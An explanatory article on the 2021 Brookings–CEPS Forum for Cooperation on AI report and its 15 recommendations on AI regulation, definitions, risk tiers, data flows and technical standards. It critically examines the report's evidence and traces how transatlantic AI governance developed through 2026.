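# The FCAI report "Strengthening international cooperation on AI" (2021) and transatlantic AI governance

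## What was the Forum for Cooperation on AI, and why did it call for cooperation in 2021?

The Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI) is a series of closed discussions about AI policy between government officials and experts from companies, universities and civil society. Two think tanks run it, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. The participating governments, or FCAI governments, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In October 2021 the forum published its first report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021), which made 15 recommendations to these governments: ten on regulation and data, four on technical standards, and one on large joint research projects. By then all seven had an AI strategy or plan but none had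 a general AI law in force, and the authors thought this was the time to bring future rules closer together.

### The forum and the authors

Brookings and CEPS began the forum in 2019 as a transatlantic project, according to Brookings and CEPS's *FCAI publishes progress report “Strengthening international cooperation on AI”* (2021), though Brookings' commentary on the launch, *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies*, gives the date as early 2020. Canada, the EU, the UK and the US took part first, and Australia, Japan and Singapore joined later. The roundtables started in June 2020, and the report draws on the first eight, as well as on interviews and the authors' research. The forum still meets, and Brookings lists a 29th dialogue in March 2026.

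The dialogues follow the Chatham House rule, according to an editor's note in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, which presumably helps officials speak freely. Kerry and colleagues write that areas for cooperation "emerged" from the dialogues, but readers cannot check which government favoured an idea or objected to it. The recommendations are their own and bind no government.

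Cameron Kerry and Joshua Meltzer, two of the report's five authors, had worked in government. Kerry had been general counsel and acting secretary of the US Department of Commerce, where he led the Obama administration's work on consumer privacy. Meltzer had been a trade negotiator and diplomat for Australia, and he sat on a committee for Australia's AI Action Plan, one of the policies the report describes. Andrea Renda headed the CEPS unit on regulation, innovation and the digital economy and had taught at Duke Law School. Alex Engler had worked as a data scientist at policy institutes and had run a master's programme in computational policy analysis at the University of Chicago. Rosanna Fanni coordinated the digital forum at CEPS and had been a visiting researcher at Brookings in 2020–2021. Brookings' current page on the forum omits Engler from its list of authors, but his name is on the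 report's title page.

The report is easy to confuse with *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, a Brookings brief that Meltzer and Kerry published in February 2021. The brief advises the new Biden administration on American interests, recommending that it give priority to the EU, respond to China and make more use of trade agreements. It mentions the forum only in passing. The report does take up one idea from the brief, that governments might settle their differences faster by working on a joint project than by debating principles in the abstract.

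Brookings and CEPS both take money from companies with a stake in the subject, and the report discloses this. The Brookings donors it names are Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, Deloitte, MasterCard, McKinsey & Company, the University of Pennsylvania, the World Bank, the US National Science Foundation and the US State Department, which is the foreign ministry of one of the seven governments. Facebook, Google and Microsoft are donor members of CEPS. The report includes a statement that no donation influenced its findings, and nothing in the text shows otherwise. But several of these companies sell AI across borders and would benefit from compatible rules. The report's forecast that AI could add US$13 trillion to world output by 2030 also comes from McKinsey's research arm. However, the report argues that large companies cope with divergent rules better than small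 ones do, so its case suits the donors less than it first appears to.

Brookings launched the report on 27 October 2021 at its online event *Aligning Technology Governance with Democratic Values* (2021). Nadine Dorries, then the British minister for digital policy, gave the keynote and called the report "excellent" and a "helpful step". Officials from Australia, Canada and the US discussed it with representatives of IBM and Twitter. This was a friendly audience, since the UK took part in the forum and IBM gave money to Brookings. Brookings is also the source for Dorries's praise.

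### The policy setting in 2021

Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in 2017. By 2021 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, counted about 60 countries with AI policies. Most of these policies covered research funding, training and ethical principles. Forty-two countries had signed the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, a non-binding text that includes respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The G7 had started the Global Partnership on AI, in which 18 countries and the EU ran expert working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work.

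In April 2021 the European Commission departed from this pattern by proposing the EU AI Act, the first attempt at a comprehensive AI law, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. The US relied on guidance to its agencies. In 2020 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees them, told agencies how to approach AI in their own fields and explicitly rejected a precautionary approach. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Japan's government considered binding rules for all sectors unnecessary "at the moment", and Singapore had issued voluntary guidance. Only the EU among the seven had therefore proposed a general AI law. The EU had also just set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) with the US, a forum of ministers with AI on its agenda.

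Kerry and colleagues summarise the seven governments' policies and spending in their Table 1, but its investment figures are too unreliable for comparing countries. The table converts 77 billion yen of Japanese public investment into US$70 billion. At the September 2021 exchange rate of roughly 110 yen to the dollar, the correct figure is about US$0.7 billion, a hundredth of that. The error makes Japan appear to spend more than thirty times as much as the US, which is listed at US$1.9 billion. An annex repeats the mistake and makes a similar one, converting 600 billion yen of research spending into US$546 billion. For the EU, the table gives €20 billion a year until 2030, while the main text gives about €1 billion a year and up to €20 billion until 2030. The periods also differ, since Japan's figure covers one year and Britain's covers ten. The report does warn that the table is "imprecise"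 for comparisons across countries, but this understates the conversion errors.

### The case for cooperation

The FCAI report begins its case for cooperation with research. AI development needs large data sets, computing power and skilled people, and governments that each build these alone will duplicate one another's spending. The report offers CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for sharing computing power, since its grid joins 170 centres in 42 countries. It also cites a count in which international teams had written 27.8 per cent of AI papers as of 2019. This figure only partly supports the report's case. Those researchers worked together largely through open-source software and freely posted papers, so the figure is a good reason for governments not to obstruct the exchange with visa limits or rules that keep data inside a country, but a weaker reason to create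 new official programmes.

Kerry and colleagues could point to wide agreement on stated values. One analysis of 22 sets of AI ethics principles had found accountability, privacy, fairness, transparency and cybersecurity each in more than 70 per cent of them. They treat this agreement as only a start. Two governments may both want AI to be accurate and explainable, yet choose differently when the more accurate system is harder to explain. Such choices become visible only when officials turn principles into rules.

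Much of the economic argument concerns the cost of complying with different rules in different markets. A developer may have to build a separate model for each market and change how it collects and stores data. Small companies may lack the lawyers and engineers that large ones have for this work. The report focuses especially on firms that supply a single component. It gives the example of a product that combines a language model from Canada, a video algorithm from Japan and network analysis from France, which becomes hard to sell if every component has to meet different rules in each market. The report also says aligned rules would prevent a race to the bottom, in which governments attract investment by asking less of companies.

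Trade agreements could then maintain this alignment by committing governments to international standards and open flows of data. The report calls for an open market among the seven, but also for joint export controls and screening of foreign investment to keep certain AI technologies from undemocratic governments. It also calls for the seven to pool public money for uses of AI that private companies are unlikely to supply on their own, in areas such as climate science and pandemic preparedness.

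"Strengthening international cooperation on AI" proposes limits on cooperation because of China. It describes the Chinese state's use of AI to monitor its population, and its readiness to export surveillance technology, as incompatible with democratic values. The report also warns that China's drive for technological self-sufficiency could split the internet and AI into separate systems, and it presents common rules among democracies as a counterweight. But it opposes shutting China out, because Chinese researchers wrote around 3,000 AI papers in 2018 with colleagues from the US, the EU, Australia, Canada or Japan, and global problems cannot be solved without China. The report recommends discouraging a split while preparing for one.

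### Why early, and why not identical rules

Kerry and colleagues write that alignment "is easier to achieve now than later" because in 2021 governments had not yet fixed their policies in law. This reasoning is largely sound. Once a parliament has passed a statute and companies have paid to comply with it, changing it is expensive and meets opposition. They also argue that cooperation could go unusually deep because AI policy was less tied to older legal traditions than other fields were. This claim is harder to accept. The draft AI Act built on existing EU product-safety law, the US intended to work through agencies with long-established powers, and Kerry and colleagues themselves list legal tradition among the obstacles to full convergence.

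Those obstacles are also why "Strengthening international cooperation on AI" rejects complete harmonisation, meaning the same rules everywhere. It argues that countries "legitimately differ" in strategic priorities, legal traditions, economic structure, demography and geography. International regulatory cooperation covers any arrangement by which governments bring their rules closer, from exchanging information to adopting identical law, and the authors expected cooperation to begin with the lighter forms and build up. They call the result "co-opetition", in which governments would agree on basic principles, seek joint outcomes where they could, and otherwise compete to find solutions that others might copy.

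### How good is the evidence on cost?

In making this case, the report gives only one figure for the cost of divergent rules. It wrongly attributes to the OECD a 2018 estimate that regulatory divergence costs the financial industry around US$780 billion a year, or 5 to 10 per cent of its turnover. The report's endnotes lead instead to a survey by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and Business at OECD, a body that represents national business federations and, as Public Finance Focus' *IFAC blasts $780bn cost of uneven rules* (2018) explains, advises the OECD. The mistake is understandable, since an OECD director welcomed the findings in the press release, IFAC's *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018). But it matters because readers will trust a number from an intergovernmental organisation more than one from business and professional bodies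 that used it to call for greater alignment.

The survey is available in Spanish as IFAC's *Falta de armonización normativa* (2018). In July and August 2017 the two organisations questioned 251 compliance officers, risk managers and senior executives of financial institutions in 16 countries. Respondents placed their institution's costs in a band, from under 5 per cent of annual turnover up to 75 per cent or more, and the average fell between 5 and 10 per cent. The costs they had in mind were for extra staff, training, computer systems, reorganising departments and consultants. The survey attributes these costs to unclear regulation and the difficulty of getting information about diverging requirements, so some of them may come from bad drafting rather than divergence.

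IFAC and Business at OECD "conservatively inferred" a world total of US$780 billion from these answers, without explaining their method. If that total is 5 to 10 per cent of the industry's turnover, turnover must be between US$7.8 trillion and US$15.6 trillion, but they do not give the figure they used. Respondents reported the costs themselves, and many of them manage compliance for a living. The costs are also gross, because the survey did not try to value what the differing rules achieved. The finding about small firms is somewhat more reliable because it compares respondents with one another. About a fifth of respondents at institutions with turnover below US$100 million called the costs very material, compared with 11 to 14 per cent at larger ones.

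The survey makes it plausible that divergence in AI rules costs money and burdens small firms more, but it can't be used to estimate how much. Banks and insurers in 2017 answered to many supervisors under mature bodies of law, whereas in 2021 none of the seven governments had a general AI law in force, so there was little divergence yet to measure. The costs also differ in kind. Kerry and colleagues feared that firms would have to rebuild a model for each market, which could cost far more than hiring compliance staff, or almost nothing if one version can satisfy the strictest rule everywhere. A more relevant finding for AI than the survey's total is that 76 per cent of respondents called differences in how supervisors interpret or apply rules significant or very significant. Those differences could remain even if governments adopted the same principles or the same statute.

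The report's other example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which seems to have hurt the advertising revenue of Google and Facebook less than that of smaller advertising companies. But this is the effect of one demanding law on firms of different sizes, and it would presumably be the same if every country adopted an identical law.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), an industry body, still cites the US$780 billion figure in *The Costs of Fragmentation and Possible Solutions* (2025), but now presents it as a cost to the whole world economy. GFMA also quotes the opposite view, that differing rules can stop financial stress from crossing borders "and thus serve as firewalls", but argues that the national benefits often come at a high global cost.

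A similar argument applies to AI. If seven governments adopt the same poor test for dangerous systems, all seven miss the same danger, whereas different tests would at least let them compare results. Kerry and colleagues accept that distinctive national policies can allow "mutual learning across countries", and that the benefits of cooperation depend on finding the optimal level of it. They do not say what that level is, and their concession is hard to reconcile with their advice to act early. Because governments had settled so little in 2021, alignment was easy, but nobody yet knew which rules worked. This is a small problem for a shared definition of AI or a common record of regulatory experiments, which would make national differences easier to learn from, but a much larger one for shared decisions about which uses of AI are too risky to allow.

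## What did the report propose on regulation and data, and what came of it?

The first ten recommendations differ widely in how much they would require of governments. Kerry and colleagues sort the options using a 2013 OECD chart of eleven ways governments can cooperate on regulation. The least demanding is dialogue, as in the FCAI itself. More demanding forms include mutual recognition, regulatory clauses in trade agreements and negotiated treaties. In the most demanding form, supranational institutions write one set of rules for all their members, as the EU does.

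| | Recommendation | Nearest form of cooperation on the OECD chart |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Consider international cooperation when drafting AI policy | Good regulatory practice |
| R2 | Refine a common approach to responsible AI | Dialogue |
| R3 | Agree on one definition of AI | Joint rule-making |
| R4 | Agree on the outlines of a risk-based approach | Dialogue, later perhaps aligned rules |
| R5 | Set redlines | Negotiated agreement |
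| R6 | Cooperate by sector | Networks of regulators |
| R7 | Share results of regulatory sandboxes | Exchange of information |
| R8 | Exchange practices on AI in government | Exchange of information |
| R9 | Cooperate on auditing and enforcement | Joint standards, networks of regulators |
| R10 | Assess how AI and data rules affect each other | Exchange of information |

The right-hand column is approximate. Kerry and colleagues promise to give an ideal level of cooperation and a timescale for every recommendation, but R5, R9 and R10 have no timescale. Most of the recommendations are undemanding, and only R3 and R5 clearly require the seven governments to agree on a common text.

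Recommendation R1 extended existing practice, because Canada already told officials to consider cooperation when assessing new regulation, and the US had told its agencies to plan for international engagement. The US has since become warier. In September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued at the UN Security Council against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026).

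R2 has a more substantial counterpart in the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention commits its parties to principles such as transparency, accountability and equality. The EU, the UK and the US signed it in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty goes well beyond R2, but it can't be credited to the FCAI report because the Council of Europe had begun exploring one in 2019.

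### One definition of AI

Kerry and colleagues wanted the seven governments to agree on a legal definition of AI before the EU settled its own. A narrow definition is easy to evade. If a law covers only machine learning, a developer can mix it with hand-written rules and argue that the product is something else. The law would also not cover later techniques. A broad definition avoids these problems but may include ordinary software. Canada's wording in 2021 covered technology for tasks that "would ordinarily require biological brainpower", which could include a pocket calculator. The report still prefers a broad definition, apparently because a risk-based law would leave harmless systems alone anyway.

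The definitions of AI then in use, listed in the report's Table 3, are worded differently enough that a simple credit-scoring model counts as AI under some but not others. To build such a model, a bank applies logistic regression, a statistical technique much older than modern AI, to records of past borrowers to find a weight for each fact about them, such as income or missed payments. For a new applicant, the bank adds up the weighted facts to get a number *z*, then uses the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) to turn it into a probability of default.

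| Government | Wording in 2021, shortened | Is the credit model AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Technologies that "solve problems autonomously" | Perhaps, if no loan officer is involved |
| Canada | Tasks that normally need "biological brainpower" | Yes, because loan officers used to do this work |
| EU (draft AI Act) | Software built with listed techniques that produces outputs such as predictions | Yes, because the list included statistical methods |
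| Japan | Machine learning and related software | Probably, because the weights come from data |
| Singapore | Technologies that "seek to simulate human traits" and produce an output | Doubtful, because it predicts but hardly simulates a person |
| UK | Systems for tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence" | Yes |
| US (2019 defence act) | Any of five descriptions, one of them a system that can "learn from experience" | Probably |

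Official definitions of AI have since moved closer together. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition, which the FCAI report had recommended as a starting point. The old version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The new one describes a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. It adds "content" to the outputs, to make clear that text and image generators are covered, and allows the objectives to be implicit. The definition in the final EU AI Act, quoted in full in ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), uses nearly the same words, as does the one in the Council of Europe convention. This is close to what R3 recommended, but the OECD's experts were already working on the definition in 2021, and there is no evidence that the FCAI report influenced them.

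US federal law still defines AI in the OECD's older wording, which Congress adopted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, effective January 2021. The FCAI report, published nine months later, lists only the more complicated definition from the 2019 defence act, which made the US look further from the OECD than it was.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order defines the new term using the existing statute, so the legal scope has not changed. However, it also tells Kratsios to propose a new statutory definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had 60 days to do so, which would have given him until late November. Wiley warns of problems if federal terms diverge from those in international standards and state laws. Some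 divergence has already begun, as California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term and some federal web pages use both (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

Similar wording has not settled the status of the credit model, even within the EU. The Act's definition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are meant to explain it. Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* (2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over the credit model's technique had delayed the guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) lists four kinds of software that the guidelines treat as outside the Act: systems that improve or speed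 up established optimisation methods such as logistic regression, basic data processing, classical heuristics such as a chess program that doesn't learn, and simple prediction from averages. According to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the regression systems are excluded because they can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

This is hard to reconcile with a definition based on inference, and ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, argues that logistic regression falls within the Act. This matters because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The exclusion could exempt many lenders' and insurers' systems from the duties for high-risk uses, as Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out, although the guidelines do not bind courts or regulators. Two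 banks could therefore refuse the same applicant for the same reasons but have different duties because one used an older technique, which a technology-neutral definition was supposed to prevent. In the US, the model easily fits the statutory definition, but this has little legal effect because lending discrimination laws apply whatever method a bank uses.

### Agreeing on risk

R4 depends on the idea that regulation should demand more of AI systems that could do more harm. Most of the seven governments had already endorsed that idea. Kerry and colleagues call this "a crucial opportunity for regulatory alignment", then raise questions that show how much the governments still had to agree on.

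Governments have to decide which risks should count. Regulators usually look at physical safety and individual rights. The report adds collective risks that existing methods may miss, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, damage to the democratic process, science that depends on systems nobody can fully explain, and unintended effects when many algorithms interact. Governments also have to decide what to compare the risks with. An AI system that makes mistakes may still be safer than current practice, and the report suggests that failing to use a proven system could be irresponsible.

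The Commission had first considered only two risk levels, high and low, but its 2021 draft AI Act had four: banned, high-risk, a small group with moderate risk, and everything else. The report proposes a register showing how each government classifies each use, which would help developers even if the classifications never converged. Developers know how a system works, while the organisations using it know the circumstances, which matters in deciding who should assess it. The draft required an outside body to assess remote biometric identification and AI in products that already needed such checks, and let providers of other high-risk systems do their own assessments. Kerry and colleagues want checks to continue after release, because a system that keeps learning can become dangerous later. They suggest repeat assessments, monitoring, redress for people harmed, and, as a last resort, withdrawal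 from the market.

The EU and the US both described their approach as risk-based, but the EU protected certain interests in advance, while the US weighed them case by case. EU lawmakers put credit scoring in the high-risk tier because it can harm people's rights, and the duties apply however useful a particular model is. The 2020 American guidance told agencies that "it is not necessary to mitigate every foreseeable risk" and that they should look for harm whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits. An agency following it would first ask whether existing law was enough, and would count cheaper or wider lending in the model's favour. The report describes this difference, but calling the two policies "broadly parallel" is too optimistic.

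The EU kept its risk tiers in the final AI Act, which became law in August 2024, and added separate duties for general-purpose models. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring and from August 2027 to AI inside regulated products. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, largely because the supporting technical standards were late. More than five years after the FCAI report, the duties for the high-risk tier, the most important in the EU's system, do not yet apply.

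The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary framework in January 2023. It has four functions: govern (assign responsibility for AI), map (work out a system's context and possible harms), measure (test for those harms) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST sets no risk tiers and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Because the framework sets out a method rather than legal duties, other governments can use it without changing their laws. NIST has published comparisons of it with Singapore's testing framework and Japan's guidelines for business, which is the sort of practical alignment R4 proposed. NIST had started this work before the report.

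White House policy has changed more. President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. A January 2025 order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In December 2025 President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The December order also tied some federal broadband money to states' AI policies, according to Miller Johnson's *New Executive Order Promotes Minimally Burdensome Federal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. A June 2026 order moved towards evaluating advanced models before release. But it relies on voluntary cooperation and expressly disclaims any power to license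 models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

The rest of the group did not adopt the tiers either. Canada's government proposed a law on "high-impact" AI systems in 2022, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that promotes the technology and contains no risk tiers or fines. As in 2021, the governments largely agree that regulation should be based on risk, but they have not agreed on which systems are risky or what their makers must do.

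### Redlines

A redline is a use of AI that governments agree to prohibit outright. The report suggests starting R5 with a short list of uses, such as generalised social scoring by governments, in which the state rates people on their behaviour and treats them accordingly. Governments would add other uses as agreement grew. Kerry and colleagues also hoped that a common list would set democracies apart from China. None of the seven was planning a social scoring system, so it was an easy place to start, but a ban would have changed little. The report notes that other candidates need more careful drafting. A ban on manipulation, for instance, has to distinguish a toy that encourages children to do something dangerous from ordinary persuasive software.

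The EU has gone furthest. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 (*AI Act AI system definition and insurance*). They cover social scoring by companies as well as governments, harmful manipulation, and the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age, disability or poverty. The Act also bans predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, collecting facial images indiscriminately to build databases, recognising emotions at work or school, and inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. Police may not use live facial recognition in public spaces except in certain serious cases. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems for generating child sexual abuse material. The list has grown over time, as the report recommended, but the Commission proposed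 the original bans six months before the report came out.

None of the other six governments appears to have a comparable general list. The closest American example is a Texas law, in force since January 2026, which bars state and local government from social scoring with AI and prohibits systems designed to incite self-harm. A 2025 federal law punishes people who publish intimate deepfakes without consent, but it does not ban the tools used to make them. Britain and Australia announced plans in 2025 to act against nudification tools. This suggests that governments agree more readily on a specific abuse with identifiable victims than on the broad political uses the report began with. The Council of Europe convention requires its parties to consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium, but it does not name any.

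### Moving data across borders

Data was the one area where governments already had detailed and conflicting laws. Under the GDPR, companies can send personal data freely to a country outside the EU if the Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which finds that the country protects data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The US has no general privacy law, so the two sides created schemes for companies that promised to follow European principles. The second scheme, Privacy Shield, dated from 2016.

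The EU's Court of Justice struck down the EU-US Privacy Shield in July 2020 in a case known as Schrems II, after the Austrian activist Max Schrems, whose complaint began it. The court objected that American intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data and that Europeans had no adequate way to seek redress in American courts. Exporters can still use standard contract clauses, but they have to check that the destination country's law does not override the contract's protections. This requirement also affected transfers to Australia and Singapore. Georgetown law professor Anupam Chander, whom Kerry and colleagues cite, calls the effect "soft data localization", because keeping data in Europe becomes the safest choice even though no law requires it.

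The report calls the US an "outlier" whose patchy privacy laws weaken its case for free data flows, and suggests that Congress may need to put limits on surveillance into statute. It also faults European regulators for reading the GDPR too narrowly, saying that they accept few methods of anonymising data and require consent too often, which prevents researchers from exploring data for purposes they had not foreseen. The main evidence is a 2021 report by three networks of European academies, which found "no workable mechanism for sharing health data for public sector research" with countries outside Europe. Kerry and colleagues infer that other fields must face greater obstacles, since the GDPR gives research special treatment. This does not follow, because health records are among the most tightly protected data, while much of climate science, for example, uses no personal data.

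In R10, the report recommends only joint study of these effects, an exchange on obstacles to data sharing, and funding for research on techniques that protect privacy. In federated learning, for example, each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' records and passes on only the changes to the model, so the hospitals don't have to pool their records. With differential privacy, analysts add random noise to results to make it hard to tell whether a particular person is in the data. The report also explains why legal permission to share data may not be enough. Cheap air-quality sensors in two cities may use different hardware and units, and their readings depend on humidity and the distance to the nearest road, so researchers must adjust the data before comparing them.

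Kerry and colleagues correctly predicted a new adequacy decision on data transfers, based on principles for companies and administrative limits on surveillance, and a lawsuit against it. They thought the decision would be only a stopgap. In October 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and set up a review court for complaints from abroad. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision for the resulting EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The court refused in September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the next month. The appeal does not suspend the decision, so companies can rely on the framework unless the higher court annuls it.

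The framework is fragile because it rests on an executive order, which a president can revoke. In January 2025 the Trump administration also dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog the Commission had relied on, leaving the board without a quorum. Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law, most recently in 2024, despite a bipartisan attempt. The EU has moved somewhat further towards the report's position. A 2025 regulation creates a system for reusing health data in research, although most of those rules apply only from 2029. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. These changes address complaints from many companies and researchers, and nothing connects them to the FCAI report in particular.

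### Sectors, sandboxes, government use and auditing

The remaining recommendations, R6 to R9, are mostly for exchanges between officials. The clearest result on sectoral cooperation (R6) is in medical devices. The American, British and Canadian regulators issued ten joint principles for machine learning in October 2021, the month the report came out, so they must have worked on them independently. In regulatory sandboxes (R7), firms test products under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox or to join another state's. But the seven governments do not seem to have created the shared platform that the report proposed, which might one day let a firm test its product in one country and use the result in all seven.

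On government use (R8), the US told its agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. This resembles the report's advice on accountability, but it is a national policy. The seven have not combined their buying power through common procurement rules. Cooperation on auditing (R9) has gone further. All seven belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it launched in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests of AI models, including in several languages. The network grew out of concern about the most advanced models, a subject the 2021 report hardly discusses.

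## What did it propose on standards, China and joint research, and what came of it?

Recommendations R11 to R14 concern technical standards, and R15 proposes joint research. A technical standard describes an agreed way to do something, such as testing a model for bias or recording where its training data came from. Standards are voluntary, but AI laws are often too general to apply without them. For example, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and developers will look to standards for what that means.

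### How a voluntary standard gains force

Under the AI Act, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two bodies made up of Europe's national standards organisations, to write standards on subjects the Act covers. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts a text, and the national organisations comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks that the text reflects the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not.

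A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could ignore the standard, but it would then have to show regulators that its own methods satisfy the law, which few small firms would want to do. Standards with this legal effect are called harmonised standards. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls them "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

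Standards can also become binding through contracts, for example when a bank buys only from suppliers with a certain certificate. Other standards spread without a vote. Kerry and colleagues note that free software for building models, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, can become a standard in practice once enough developers use it.

The members of ISO and the IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, are national organisations, such as ANSI for the US and the Standards Administration of China. ISO gives each country one vote. The IEC had 62 full members in 2021, and a standard passed if two-thirds voted for it and fewer than a quarter of the votes were negative. If all 62 voted, a standard needed 42 votes in favour, and 16 votes against would block it. China's size therefore gives it no extra votes. The EU has no vote of its own, but its member states vote separately,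 so Europe has far more votes than either China or the US.

In most projects of the IEEE, an engineers' association, individuals pay a fee to take part and vote. At least 75 per cent of the voting group must return a ballot, and 75 per cent of those must approve. A country or company can gain influence by sending more experts.

### The stepwise plan and the late European standards

Kerry and colleagues recommended starting with terminology (R11), because engineers can't agree on how to measure trustworthy AI before they agree on what it is. Standards for managing AI within an organisation would follow, and then standards for particular uses, such as self-driving cars, once there was enough experience. They also wanted a database of all AI standards in development. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative launched in 2022, now keeps a similar database.

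The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has largely followed this order, though it began work in 2018, three years before the report, and did not need its advice. It published a standard on terminology in July 2022, guidance on risk management in February 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, in December 2023. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, chooses controls and audits itself regularly. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures and does not show that any particular model is accurate or fair. The EU and the US had also updated a joint list of AI definitions by April 2024, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024).

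The EU followed a different order. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, before the Act was adopted, and the Act then set dates for the legal duties although the standards did not yet exist. In some areas, the Commission wanted standards where there was, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter, "no existing state of the art". R11 was meant to avoid this problem. ISO/IEC 42001 could not simply replace the missing standards, because it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, while the Act obliges providers to protect people's health, safety and rights.

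JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard on quality management, EN 18286, which came out in summer 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the standard's reference was in the Official Journal, which made it the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). A company that follows it is not thereby presumed to meet the requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight, because those need separate standards.

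Most of the others are late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). They also agreed to skip the usual second vote if a draft passed the first. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards are now expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission is writing interim guidelines in case the standards miss the deadline. The high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, so some companies may have only months to adapt.

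These shortcuts also conflict with the report's aim of an inclusive process. Experts usually take part at their own or their employer's expense, which favours large companies. Under R14, governments would pay for academics and small firms to attend, and for more meetings in less developed countries. China already paid for attendance at meetings it hosted. The report's annex lists only one comparable budget among the seven governments, Canada's C$8.6 million over five years for developing and adopting AI standards.

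### The gap in trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. But it covers only goods. An exporter's government can invoke the agreement if another country sets unusual requirements for a medical scanner with built-in diagnostic AI, but not if the exporter sells the same AI to hospitals as an online service. R13 proposes equivalent rules for services, first in free trade agreements and later in the WTO.

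The gap is somewhat narrower than Kerry and colleagues suggest, because the WTO's agreement on services gives international standards a minor role in judging national rules. In December 2021 more than 60 WTO members, including all seven governments and China, also agreed to encourage open and transparent ways of writing technical standards for services. They had been negotiating this for years before the report came out. The 2021 agreement falls well short of R13 because it does not require governments to use international standards.

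### China in the standards bodies

Under R12, the seven governments would encourage Chinese participation in standards bodies, agree on consequences for anyone who strategically stalls standards, and keep the bodies led by industry. Kerry and colleagues worried that China, where the state directs standards work, might use standards to help its companies abroad while keeping its own market closed. But they thought that without effective international standards, countries that buy Chinese digital infrastructure would be more likely to adopt Chinese standards, which would deepen the split they feared.

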